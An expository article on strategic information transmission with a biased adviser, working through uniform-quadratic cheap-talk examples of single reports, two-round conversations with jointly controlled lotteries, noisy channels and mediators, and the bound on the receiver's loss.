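# Multi-round conversation and dynamic cheap talk: when longer exchange with a biased adviser conveys more than one report

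## What a single report from a biased adviser can convey

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that carries no direct reward or penalty, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Most advice is of this kind. For example, an economist tells a central bank how close a recession is, and the bank then decides alone what to do. This becomes a problem when the adviser wants a somewhat different decision from the one the listener would make with the same facts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in a single report, such an adviser can credibly name a range that contains the truth but not the exact value. The further apart the two parties' wishes are, the less the report conveys.

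Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, later showed that a conversation can do better than a single report, even when one side is strictly better informed than the other. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, list more extensive communication among the ways to get more information from a biased expert, along with consulting other experts and writing contracts. To measure what extra rounds add, one needs to know exactly how much a single report can convey.

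### A job candidate and an employer

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a company that wants to hire her but does not know her ability. Sally is the sender, who sends messages, and Rayco is the receiver, who hears them and makes the decision. Sally's ability is the state, the fact that only the sender knows. A "type" is a sender who knows a particular state, so an able Sally and a less able Sally are two types.

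Suppose Rayco can offer Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Most of the theory covers cases where the adviser's and the listener's interests partly agree. Suppose ability varies along a scale, and the more able Rayco thinks Sally is, the more demanding and better paid the job it gives her. Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her a little, so that she earns more, but not so much that she gets a job she cannot handle. If her ability is θ, she would most like Rayco to believe it is θ + b, where b is her bias and is known to both of them.

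An equilibrium here consists of a plan for what the sender says in each state and a plan for what the receiver does after each message. Neither party can gain by changing only its own plan, and the receiver infers from each message what the sender's plan implies about the state. The meaning of a message depends only on these plans, so Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco understood the code.

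There is always an equilibrium, called the babbling equilibrium, in which Sally's report conveys nothing. Rayco ignores whatever she says, so she has no reason to say anything informative, and since she doesn't, Rayco is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when the two sides have no conflict, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The limits that follow apply to a sender who tells the truth only when it is in their interest.

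### The uniform-quadratic model

The standard example turns this story into arithmetic. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, state it as follows. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, and before any talk the receiver considers every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action y, which is also a number. The losses are

- receiver: (y − θ)²
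- sender: (y − θ − b)², with b above 0.

The receiver's ideal action is therefore θ and the sender's is θ + b. Both want a higher action in a higher state, but their ideal actions always differ by b. Because each loss is the squared distance from the ideal action, one large miss produces a greater loss than several smaller misses that add up to the same distance.

With a squared loss, the receiver does best by choosing the average of the states that are still possible. If the receiver learns that the state lies in an interval of length L, the best action is the midpoint, and the expected loss is the variance of the state within that interval, L²/12. With no information, the interval is [0,1], the action is 1/2 and the expected loss is 1/12.

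In this model, the receiver cannot rely on exact reports. Suppose b is 1/10. If the receiver took every reported number at face value, a sender who saw 0.3 would report 0.4 and get the action it wanted. If the receiver subtracted 0.1 from every report, the sender would report 0.5 instead. But Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can convey information without being precise, so a biased sender can still be informative. If the receiver will believe only one of a few coarse claims, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender.

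### Why the report names an interval

The sender cares about a message only for the action it leads to. In effect, the sender faces a menu of actions and picks the one nearest to θ + b. As θ rises, the nearest action moves up the menu, so the types who choose any given action form an interval.

The menu can also contain only a finite number of actions. For any two neighbouring actions, some type c is indifferent between them, so its ideal action, c + b, lies exactly halfway between the two. Everyone who chooses the lower action has a state no higher than c, and the lower action is the average of those states, so it is no higher than c either. The lower action is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. Only a finite number of actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives a version of this argument for a much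 wider class of preferences.

The result is a partition equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the state. The original proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found a counterexample to some of its steps and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

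The same indifferent type fixes the lengths of the intervals. Let an interval of length L end at the cutoff c, and let the next one have length L′. The receiver's two actions are the midpoints, c − L/2 and c + L′/2, and the point halfway between them is c + (L′ − L)/4. Indifference requires this to equal c + b, so

L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so reports become vaguer toward the end of the scale that the sender favours. The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course interprets this vagueness as a deterrent to exaggeration. A sender near the cutoff is tempted to say "high", but "high" covers such a wide range that the receiver's response would be higher than even the biased sender wants.

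How many intervals fit? If the first has length L, then N of them have a total length of NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which is NL + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must be 1 and L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

An equilibrium with two intervals requires a bias b below 1/4, one with three requires b below 1/12, and one with four requires b below 1/24. Once b reaches 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium. The report conveys gradually less as b approaches that limit. With two intervals the cutoff is 1/2 − 2b, so at a bias of 0.24 the sender can separate only the states below 0.02 from the rest.

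Adding up the variances gives the receiver's loss with N intervals:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the loss would be if the intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their being unequal, and it rises with N. Adding an interval lowers the total whenever the bias is small enough for that interval to exist, so the receiver's loss is lowest with the largest possible number of intervals.

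### Two running examples

With a bias of 1/10, two intervals fit because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 is below 1, but three do not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 is above 1. The first interval has length 0.3, so the sender says "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for states above it, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the sender wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both responses, so the sender is indifferent. When the state is 0.25, the sender wants 0.35 and prefers to say "low", although the resulting action of 0.15 is below the 0.25 that a fully informed receiver would choose. The receiver's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.0308, which is a little over 60 percent less than with no report.

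If the bias is 3/10 instead, no cutoff c works. The two actions would be c/2 and (1 + c)/2, and their midpoint would be c/2 + 1/4. The sender at the cutoff wants c + 0.3, which is above that midpoint for every c from 0 to 1, so the cutoff type and the types just below it strictly prefer to say "high". The only equilibrium is therefore babbling, in which the receiver chooses 1/2 and bears the full loss of 1/12, about 0.0833.

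### Why the two parties rank equilibria alike

At a bias of 1/10 there are two equilibria, babbling and the split at 0.3. One might expect the sender, who wants to push the action upward, to have its own view about which is better. Before the state is known it has none. The sender's loss expands to

(y − θ)² − 2b(y − θ) + b².

The receiver's action is always the average state given the message, so y − θ averages to zero across all messages and the middle term drops out. The sender's expected loss is therefore the receiver's expected loss plus b². The sender cannot raise the average action, because the receiver knows the bias and corrects for it. Talk can change only the size of the receiver's errors, which both parties dislike equally. At a bias of 1/10, the sender expects to lose 0.0408 with the split and 0.0933 with babbling.

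Goltsman and colleagues note that the identity also holds for conversations of several rounds and for talk through a mediator whose advice the receiver can ignore. The receiver's loss alone is therefore enough to compare all of these arrangements.

The agreement ends once the sender has seen the state. With a bias of 1/10, a sender who sees 0.35 would like an action of 0.45. Babbling would yield 0.5, which is closer to that than the 0.65 the split yields. This sender would prefer babbling, but the receiver is already acting on its reports, and saying "low" would yield 0.15, which is even further from 0.45.

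The definition of equilibrium does not require the parties to play the better of the two. Wolitzky describes a criterion, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, that supports the usual choice. It discards any equilibrium in which a sender who sees the lowest state would gain by revealing that state, if it could. At a bias of 1/10, a sender at 0 wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 1/2, so it would gain by revealing the state and getting 0. In the two-interval equilibrium it gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it would not gain by revealing the state. In the uniform-quadratic model only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test, so 0.0308 and 0.0833 are the natural benchmarks for the two running examples.

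### Why asking again is not enough

A receiver who hears "high" will want to ask "how high?" Suppose the sender can foresee the receiver's plan for asking such questions, including how each question depends on earlier answers. Because the receiver acts only after the talk ends, the sender can work out at the start which action each possible series of answers will lead to and choose the whole series at once, which makes ten answers equivalent to one long message.

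A longer message is no better than a short one. Wolitzky shows that relabeling the messages in any equilibrium by the responses they produce does not change what any type gets. The argument for intervals does not depend on the number of messages. The loss at a bias of 1/10 does not fall below 0.0308, however many times the receiver asks.

A plausible series of questions can fail because the sender anticipates the later ones. Suppose the bias is 1/10 and the receiver asks whether the state is above 0.2 and, if the answer is yes, whether it is above 0.4. Honest answers would lead to actions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The second question works by itself, because a sender at 0.4 wants 0.5, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.7. The first question doesn't work. A sender at 0.2 wants exactly 0.3 and can get it by answering "yes" and then "no". Every sender between 0.1 and 0.2 also prefers 0.3 to 0.1,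 and so will falsely answer "yes" to the first question.

So something the sender cannot foresee has to happen between the answers. The receiver has no facts of its own to contribute, but it could toss a coin to decide whether to ask the second question. However, it cannot be trusted to toss the coin in private. Once it has heard "above 0.2", it always wants to know more, so it will report that the coin came up in favour of asking. The sender cannot be trusted with the coin either, because a sender at 0.2 badly wants the second question.

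### A lottery that neither party can tilt

Two people who do not trust each other can produce a fair random draw, called a jointly controlled lottery, by talking at the same moment. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the idea to work by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns in 1968 and gives its simplest form, in which each party picks 1 or 2 and what happens next depends on whether the picks match. As long as one of them picks evenly at random, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does.

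Other odds require more numbers. To stop talking with probability 4/9, for example, both parties announce a number from 0 to 8 at the same time. They add the two numbers, subtract 9 if the sum is 9 or more, and stop if the result is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Otherwise they continue. Suppose the receiver picks at random and the sender, hoping to keep the conversation going, picks 7. Talk then stops if the receiver has picked 2, 3, 4 or 5, which is four cases out of nine. The chance is the same whatever number the sender picks. It is also the same for every number the receiver could pick when the sender picks at random, so neither gains by choosing differently. The announcements must be simultaneous, because whoever spoke second could choose the outcome. Since the numbers don't depend on the state, the receiver learns nothing about it from the draw.

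A lottery of this kind is useful only at the right point in the conversation. If it is held before the sender's only report, it only chooses which one-report equilibrium the parties will play, so at a bias of 1/10 the expected loss is a weighted average of 0.0308 and 0.0833. After the last report, the receiver has a single best action, which no draw can change. Forges makes the general point that with just one round of messages, such lotteries achieve nothing that the receiver could not achieve by randomising alone. If the lottery is held between two reports, however, the sender has to give the first answer without knowing whether there will be a second, and that uncertainty allows two rounds of talk to bring the loss below 0.0308.

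## Two rounds of talk with a shared coin toss

In *The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004), a lottery determines whether the sender gives a second message. The sender and receiver first meet face to face, where the sender makes a claim about the state and both announce a number at the same moment. The two numbers together determine the lottery's outcome. If the conversation continues, the sender provides a written report and the receiver acts on everything it has heard. If it stops, the receiver acts on the first claim alone.

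Krishna and Morgan show that, in almost all cases, this conversation has an equilibrium that both parties prefer, before the adviser learns the state, to every equilibrium with a single report. This holds even for some biases so large that a single report would convey nothing.

The lottery needs simultaneous announcements, which are possible in a meeting but not by e-mail. *Collaborative Research*, a project summary that also covers decision makers with their own information, says that in many circumstances ordinary back-and-forth conveys no extra information, and raises the question of whether a meeting would do better than e-mail.

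Krishna and Morgan construct two kinds of equilibrium. In the monotonic kind, a higher state never leads to a lower action for a given outcome of the lottery. This kind improves on a single report when the bias is below 1/8, as in the running example of 1/10. In the non-monotonic kind, a higher state can lead to a lower action. It improves on a single report for biases from 1/8 up to 1/√8 (about 0.354), a range that includes the other running example, 3/10.

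### The monotonic equilibrium at a bias of 1/10

The monotonic equilibrium uses the two questions that failed earlier, first whether the state is above 0.2 and then whether it is above 0.4, but chance determines whether the second is asked.

1. The sender says whether the state is below or above 0.2. At the same time, the parties hold a lottery that stops the talk with probability 4/9. Announcing numbers from 0 to 8 gives exactly these odds.
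2. If the sender said "below", the receiver chooses 0.1 whatever the lottery's outcome.
3. If the sender said "above" and the talk stops, the receiver chooses 0.6.
4. If the sender said "above" and the talk goes on, the sender says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

Each action is the midpoint of the states that are still possible, so the receiver cannot do better. When the state is 0.4, the sender is indifferent between the actions 0.3 and 0.7, as before, so only the cutoff at 0.2 is left to check.

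A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.2² = 0.04. If it says "above", then with probability 4/9 the talk stops, the action is 0.6, and the sender loses 0.3² = 0.09. With probability 5/9 it can go on to say "below 0.4", get 0.3, and lose nothing. The expected loss from saying "above" is 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04, so this sender is indifferent too.

States below 0.2 add 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007, to the receiver's loss. States above 0.2 add 0.8³/12, about 0.0427, if the talk stops, and (0.2³ + 0.6³)/12, about 0.0187, if it continues. The total loss is 0.0433 if the talk stops, which has probability 4/9, and 0.0193 if it continues, which has probability 5/9, so the average is 0.0300. This is less than 3 percent below the 0.0308 from the best single report. The sender gains the same amount, since its expected loss is always the receiver's plus b².

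On average, the receiver does better than with a single report, even though it does a good deal worse when the talk stops. Stopping leaves it with a lopsided split at 0.2, while going on gives it a three-way split that no single report could produce. Neither split would be an equilibrium by itself. If the talk always stopped, senders just above 0.2 would understate the state, because the action 0.6 is too high for them. If it always went on, senders just below 0.2 would exaggerate. These two temptations balance when the talk stops with probability 4/9.

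### Why the risk of a stop deters exaggeration

With a squared loss, a sender's expected loss from a gamble over actions is

(mean action − θ − b)² + variance of the action.

Variance lowers every type's payoff by the same amount, but a type with a higher state gains more from a higher average action. Senders with high states can therefore prefer a gamble with a high mean and a high variance, while those with low states avoid it. Saying "above 0.2", and then "below 0.4" if the talk continues, produces such a gamble, with a mean of about 0.43 and a variance of about 0.022. The table compares it with the certain action of 0.1.

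| State | Action the sender wants | Loss from "below 0.2" | Expected loss from "above 0.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.023 |

A sender at 0.15 wants the action 0.25. If it could count on a second question, it would exaggerate, because 0.3 is much closer to 0.25 than 0.1 is. But if the conversation stopped, the action would be 0.6, which is 0.35 too high. Because the sender's loss is the square of the error, this risk outweighs the likely gain. The advantage of one claim over the other changes at a constant rate as the state rises, so if the sender at 0.2 is indifferent, every other type strictly prefers to report truthfully which side of 0.2 it is on.

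Wolitzky describes the same effect from the extreme types' point of view. Their losses grow faster than the distance from their ideal action, so the risk hurts them especially badly, and they would rather admit at once that they are extreme than face it.

The chance of a stop has to be right. If it were only 1/3, the gamble would lower the expected payoff of the sender at 0.2 by just 0.03, and that sender would exaggerate. If it were 2/3, the loss would be 0.06, and some senders above 0.2 would claim to be below 0.2.

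### Other cutoffs and other biases

The first cutoff can differ from 0.2. At a bias of 1/10, a cutoff of 0.3 requires stopping with probability 1, which is the one-report equilibrium. A lower cutoff needs a lower chance of stopping to keep the sender honest. At 0.25 that chance is about 0.67 and the receiver's loss is 0.0302. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.0300 at 0.2 and is back at 0.0302 at 0.15, where the chance of stopping is about 0.29.

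The value 0.2 is special because it is twice the bias, so the lowest interval leads to an action of b, which is exactly what a sender at 0 wants. Goltsman and colleagues later proved that, for biases up to 1/8, no conversation of any length can beat the equilibrium with this property.

When the bias is smaller, the sender can also give more detail about low states. The lowest interval has length 2b and, as in a single report, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The cutoffs are therefore 2b, 8b, 18b and so on. One of these is the cutoff for the first claim, and only senders above it face the lottery.

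For example, with a bias of 1/20, the sender first says whether the state is below or above 0.4. If it is below, the sender then says whether it is below or above 0.1, and the receiver chooses 0.05 or 0.25. If it is above, the talk stops with probability 5/8 and the receiver chooses 0.7. Otherwise the sender says whether the state is below or above 0.6, and the receiver chooses 0.5 or 0.8. The receiver's loss is 0.01583, against 0.01593 for the best single report, so the gain is well under 1 percent.

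At some isolated biases, a lottery brings no gain. When b is 1/8, 1/18 or 1/32, the best single report already has a lowest interval of length 2b, so a lottery cannot improve on it.

The limit of 1/8 on b comes from the sender at the cutoff 2b, who wants the action 3b. The honest claim leads to the action b, which is 2b too low. The strongest deterrent to exaggerating is the certainty that the talk will then stop and the receiver will choose 1/2 + b. That action is 1/2 − 2b away from what the sender wants. It deters exaggeration only if this distance is at least 2b, so b can be at most 1/8.

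Monotonic equilibria with a lower first cutoff still exist when the bias is above 1/8, but Wolitzky notes that they are worse than the best single report. At a bias of 1/5, for example, a single report splits the states at 0.1, and the receiver's loss is 0.0608. A lottery can support a first cutoff of 0.05, but this raises the loss to 0.0635. Improving on a single report at such biases requires a different design.

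### The non-monotonic equilibrium at a bias of 3/10

At a bias of 3/10, a sender with a very low state has little reason to admit it. Even a sender at 0 wants an action of 0.3, and a receiver who believed an honest report would choose something close to 0. Krishna and Morgan solve this by letting the lowest types share their first message with the highest types. The receiver then responds to that message with an average of the actions it would choose for each group, which suits a low type quite well.

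*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes the construction with two cutoffs and a probability of stopping. At a bias of 3/10, one version has cutoffs of about 0.02 and 0.99 and a stopping probability of about 0.65.

1. The sender says "middle" if the state is between 0.02 and 0.99, and "extreme" otherwise.
2. After "middle", the talk is over and the receiver chooses 0.505.
3. After "extreme", the talk stops with probability 0.65. The receiver then chooses about 0.34, the average of the states in the two end pieces. This is below 1/2 because the lower piece is twice as long as the upper one.
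4. If the talk goes on instead, the sender says which end the state is at, and the receiver chooses 0.01 or 0.995.

Both cutoff types must be indifferent between the two first messages. The sender at 0.02 wants 0.32. "Middle" gives it 0.505, a loss of about 0.034. "Extreme" gives it 0.34 with 65 percent probability, which is close to what it wants. With 35 percent probability, it has to identify itself and gets 0.01, a loss of 0.096. The expected loss from "Extreme" is therefore also about 0.034.

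The sender at 0.99 wants 1.29, which is higher than any action the receiver would take. Saying "middle" leads to an action 0.785 below that, for a loss of about 0.616. Saying "extreme" leads either to an even lower action, 0.34, with a loss of about 0.906, or to 0.995, with a loss of only 0.087. The average loss from "extreme" is also about 0.616.

High types therefore accept the risk of a stop for the chance to identify themselves, while low types hope for a stop and accept the risk of having to speak again. If they must speak again, both are honest. The sender at 0.02 prefers 0.01 to 0.995, which is more than twice as far from its ideal action of 0.32, and the sender at 0.99 prefers 0.995.

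The equilibrium gets its name because a higher state can lead to a lower action. A state of 0.5 always leads to an action of 0.505, but a state of 0.995 leads to an action of 0.34 if the talk stops.

The middle interval adds 0.97³/12, or about 0.0761, to the receiver's loss. The two ends add about 0.0065 if the talk stops and almost nothing if it continues, for an average of 0.0042. The total is about 0.0802, against 0.0833 when the sender conveys nothing. The gain is small because 97 percent of the time the receiver learns only that the state is not extreme.

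These values are not the only possible ones. There are two indifference conditions and three unknowns, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the solutions form a continuum, and only one of them is best. Solving the two conditions for several lower cutoffs at a bias of 3/10 gives:

| Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Chance of a stop | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.990 | 0.65 | 0.0802 |
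| 0.030 | 0.982 | 0.70 | 0.0794 |
| 0.035 | 0.978 | 0.73 | 0.0793 |
| 0.040 | 0.972 | 0.77 | 0.0793 |
| 0.050 | 0.959 | 0.86 | 0.0803 |

Wider end pieces put more states into the informative part of the conversation, but they require a higher chance that the conversation stops, which leaves the receiver confused more often. The best balance is near a lower cutoff of 0.035, where the loss is almost 5 percent lower than under babbling.

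The same design also works for biases between 1/8 and 1/4, where a single report can still convey some information. At a bias of 1/5, cutoffs of about 0.15 and 0.95 with a stopping probability of about 0.49 reduce the loss to 0.058, compared with 0.0608 for the best single report.

Two rounds of talk allow other designs. In one example by Chen and colleagues, also at a bias of 1/5, the first message reveals which of two sets of alternating intervals contains the state, and a lottery follows either message. The receiver's loss is about 0.067, worse than after a single report. They show that, with two rounds, no such design beats the simpler kind in which one of the first messages ends the talk.

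### Why the receiver cannot toss the coin alone

All of this depends on the talk stopping as often as it should. A receiver who tossed the coin in private would never report a stop, because one more answer would reduce its expected error. At a bias of 1/10, a receiver who has heard "above 0.2" expects a squared error of 0.8²/12, or about 0.053, if it has to act at once, and about 0.023 after one more honest answer.

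The sender would foresee this and exaggerate as before. The receiver would gain if it could commit to a fair coin, but in cheap talk it cannot.

Handing the coin to the sender fails for another reason. After saying "above 0.2", a sender at 0.5 wants the conversation to stop, because stopping leads to the action 0.6, which is its ideal. Every sender between 0.35 and 0.55 prefers to stop, while the others above 0.2 prefer to go on. If the sender controlled the coin, the result would therefore reveal something about the state and would no longer work as a lottery.

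### The temptation to resume talking

A fair lottery can decide whether the conversation stops, but it cannot make the parties obey. Suppose the sender has said "above 0.2" and the lottery has come up "stop". The sender could still say whether the state is above 0.4, and the receiver would have reason to believe the answer. Averaged over the remaining states, both would be better off, so we need to explain why they would stay silent.

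If the parties kept talking after the lottery result was to stop, and the sender knew in advance that they would, the threat of a stop would have no force and the first claim would not be credible. The lottery produces its small gain only if the parties will pass up a larger gain 4 times out of 9 after the sender has said "above".

Formally, silence is also an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues define a stop as a point after which the parties babble, and babbling is a possible continuation whatever has been said before. The sender may keep talking after a stop, but the receiver will ignore the messages, so neither party can gain by breaking the silence alone.

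This construction is correct, but it oddly requires the parties to coordinate on the informative continuation after one outcome of the lottery and on babbling after the other, although the outcome changes nothing about the state or their interests. The criterion that favours the most informative one-report equilibrium rules out equilibria in which the lowest type would gain by revealing itself. After "above 0.2", the lowest type is 0.2, which wants an action of 0.3. Babbling gives it 0.6, and revealing itself would give it 0.2, which is closer. The criterion therefore accepts the split at 0.4 but rejects the babbling that the construction also needs.

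Senders between 0.35 and 0.55 prefer the action that follows a stop, so they would not welcome more talk. But their preference may not be enough to prevent more talk, because if the other types were willing to answer, the receiver would learn something from a refusal.

The objection also applies to a single report. In the best single report at a bias of 1/10, the receiver hears "above 0.3" and chooses 0.65. If the parties could then talk once more, the sender could credibly split the remaining states at 0.45, and a sender who expected this and whose state was just below 0.3 would no longer admit that it was below 0.3. The one-report model avoids the problem only because it does not allow a second report. Adding one more round would not solve it, because the states above 0.45 could be split again at 0.525, those above 0.525 at 0.5625, and so on without end. A strict ban on passing up useful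 talk would therefore undermine both the benchmark of 0.0308 and the improvement on it.

Blume and Sobel (1995), in *Communication-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games*, propose a solution to this regress. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if new opportunities to talk would not upset it, counting only alternatives that are themselves stable in this sense as threats. Formally, they divide the equilibria into good ones, which no other good equilibrium can destabilise, and bad ones, which some good equilibrium can. They prove that communication-proof equilibria exist in the simple games they study.

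The test can be demanding. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) applies it to games in which two players with private preferences talk before trying to coordinate. These games have a large and varied set of equilibria, but only a narrow subset survives, in which the players always coordinate. An equilibrium that requires the parties to leave useful things unsaid might therefore not survive such a test.

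At a bias of 3/10 the temptation is far stronger. A receiver who has heard "extreme" and then "stop" knows that the state is almost 0 or almost 1, but has to choose 0.34. Its expected squared error is about 0.216, more than two and a half times the error with no communication. One more message saying "high" would remove nearly all of this error. High types would be eager to send it, and the silence of the rest would then reveal that they are low. But if low types expected to be identified in the end, they would never say "extreme", because even the sender at 0 prefers 0.505 to an action near 0. Only high types would then say "extreme", so it would mean "high", and at this bias too many other senders would want to use it, which would leave only babbling.

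An interruption that the parties could not undo would avoid the problem. If the receiver sometimes had to act as soon as the meeting ended, for reasons unrelated to the state, stopping would not depend on a convention and the parties would not need a lottery. But the interruption would have to occur with about the right probability, and the sender would have to make its first claim before knowing whether it would occur.

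## A mediator or a noisy channel between the two

An interruption that neither party can undo is easier to arrange if the message has to pass through an unreliable channel or a neutral go-between. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, retell an example by the economist Roger Myerson. A sender can release a messenger pigeon, which gets lost half the time. One type of sender wants the receiver to identify it and releases the pigeon. The other wants to stay hidden and keeps the pigeon at home. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it was lost or never sent, so the second type stays hidden. If every pigeon arrived, its absence would expose the second type, which would then release a pigeon too, and its arrival would no longer help the receiver tell the types apart.

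### Noisy talk at a bias of 1/10

In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) add an unreliable channel to the uniform-quadratic model. The sender's message is a number between 0 and 1. With a small probability, the channel replaces it with a random number from the same range, and the receiver cannot see whether this has happened.

At a bias of 1/10, suppose the channel replaces one message in 126. The sender and receiver set aside two numbers as code words, and the sender does the following:

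- If the state is below 0.04, it sends any number at random except the two code words.
- If the state is between 0.04 and 0.32, it sends the first code word.
- If the state is above 0.32, it sends the second.

Noise is drawn at random from a continuous range, so it has zero probability of matching either of the two code words exactly. A receiver who gets a code word therefore knows it is genuine and chooses the midpoint of the corresponding interval, 0.18 or 0.66. Any other number may come from a low state or from the channel. With probability 5/6 it comes from a low state, which averages 0.02, and with probability 1/6 it is noise, in which case the state averages 0.5. The receiver's best action is therefore 5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.1.

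A sender at 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.18, and a sender at 0.32 wants 0.42, which is halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. Both are indifferent, so this is an equilibrium with three intervals. Without noise, at most two are possible at this bias. Noise makes the third possible because it raises the receiver's response to a low report from 0.02 to 0.1, much closer to what senders with low states want.

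Noise also harms the receiver, and Blume and colleagues separate the effects. If the receiver could have this three-way split without noise, its loss would be 0.0280. Losing one message in 126 would raise the loss to 0.0285 even if the receiver could recognise the random messages. Because it cannot, it has to choose 0.1 where 0.02 would usually be better, and the loss rises to 0.0300. That is still below 0.0308, the loss from the best single report through a perfect channel.

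The channel could also simply lose messages. Senders below 0.04 would then stay silent, as with the pigeon, and silence would mean the same as an unreserved number.

A small enough amount of noise improves on the best single report for every bias below 1/2, except the isolated values, such as 1/8, at which a lottery brings no gain either. Between 1/4 and 1/2, where a single report conveys nothing, any amount of noise helps, as long as some messages get through. Noise also helps for a different reason than the two-round lottery, which works because the sender's loss rises more than proportionally with the distance from the ideal action. Noise can help even if the loss is simply that distance.

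### A mediator at a bias of 3/10

A mediator is a neutral third party who hears the sender's report in private and recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. Goltsman and colleagues show that for biases below 1/2 a mediator cannot do better than a channel with the right amount of noise. At a bias of 3/10, the best mediator can work like this:

1. The sender tells the mediator whether the state is below or above 2/15, which is about 0.133.
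2. After "below", the mediator recommends 0.3.
3. After "above", the mediator recommends 17/30, about 0.567, with probability 45/52. With probability 7/52, or about 13 percent, it recommends 0.3 anyway.

The receiver has no reason to depart from either recommendation. It hears 17/30 only if the state is above 2/15, and 17/30 is the midpoint of those states. When it hears 0.3, the state is below 2/15 with probability 8/15 and above 2/15 with probability 7/15. The state averages 1/15 in the first case and 17/30 in the second, so its expected value is exactly 0.3.

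A sender at 2/15 wants 13/30, which is halfway between 0.3 and 17/30, so it is indifferent to which of the two the receiver chooses. Senders with lower states prefer 0.3 and can guarantee it by saying "below". Those with higher states prefer 17/30 and say "above" because that gives them the best available chance of it.

Three quarters of the time, the receiver hears 17/30 and its expected squared error is about 0.063. The rest of the time, it hears 0.3 and its expected squared error is about 0.092, which is more than the 0.0833 under babbling. The average is 0.07, 16 percent less than under babbling. Two rounds of talk reduced the loss by only about 5 percent.

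The scheme works because of the 13 percent of misleading recommendations. Without them, the recommendation for low states would have to be 1/15, and too many senders would want to avoid it. A sender above 2/15 prefers 17/30 and would never say "below", even occasionally, so the sender cannot supply the randomness itself. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who only passed reports on, or withheld parts of them, would add nothing, since the sender could do that alone.

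The mediator or channel also has to be the only route to the receiver, because the first message can be informative only if the sender has no way to correct it. Suppose senders with high states use a channel that loses 7 messages in 52, and can send everything twice. Both copies get lost less than 2 percent of the time, so silence almost always means a low state, and the receiver's best response to it falls from 0.3 to about 0.12. A sender at 0.1, who wants 0.4, would then rather claim a high state.

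### A limit on every kind of talk

To show that no mediator can do better, Goltsman and colleagues derive a formula for the receiver's loss in any equilibrium from a condition on the sender and one on the receiver. R denotes the receiver's expected loss, S(θ) the sender's expected loss when the state is θ, and m(θ) the average action in that state.

**The sender tells the truth.** In equilibrium no type gains by imitating another. If the state rises slightly, the sender's best plan is almost unchanged, so its loss changes only because its ideal action has moved. The squared distance (y − θ − b)² falls at the rate 2(y − θ − b) as θ rises, and therefore

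S(θ) = S(0) − 2 ∫ (m(t) − t − b) dt, with t running from 0 to θ.

Now average this over all states. The term for a given t enters the loss of every type above t, which is a share 1 − t of them all, so

average of S = S(0) − 2 ∫ (1 − t)(m(t) − t − b) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The receiver always chooses its best action, which is the average state given what it has heard. The action therefore averages 1/2, and the product of action and state has the same average as the square of the action. Expanding (y − θ)² then gives R = 1/3 − average of θy.

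These facts are enough to work out the integral. The part with m(t) is the average action minus the average of θy, which is 1/2 − (1/3 − R), or 1/6 + R. The part with t is 1/6 and the part with b is b/2, so the integral equals R − b/2 and

average of S = S(0) − 2R + b.

The sender's average loss is also R + b², as in every arrangement of this kind. Setting the two expressions equal gives

R = [b(1 − b) + S(0)] / 3.

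The receiver's loss R thus depends only on the bias and on S(0), the lowest type's loss. The formula matches the earlier results. In the best single report at a bias of 1/10, a sender at 0 wants 0.1 and gets 0.15, so S(0) is 0.0025 and R is 0.0925/3, or 0.0308. Under babbling at a bias of 3/10, the same sender wants 0.3 and gets 0.5, so S(0) is 0.04 and R is 0.25/3, or 0.0833.

Since S(0) cannot be negative, the receiver's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, and it equals this bound only if a sender at 0 gets its ideal action b for certain. The bound applies to talk of any length, with or without lotteries, noise or a mediator, because a sender can still imitate another type's entire plan and the receiver still ends by choosing the average of the states it considers possible.

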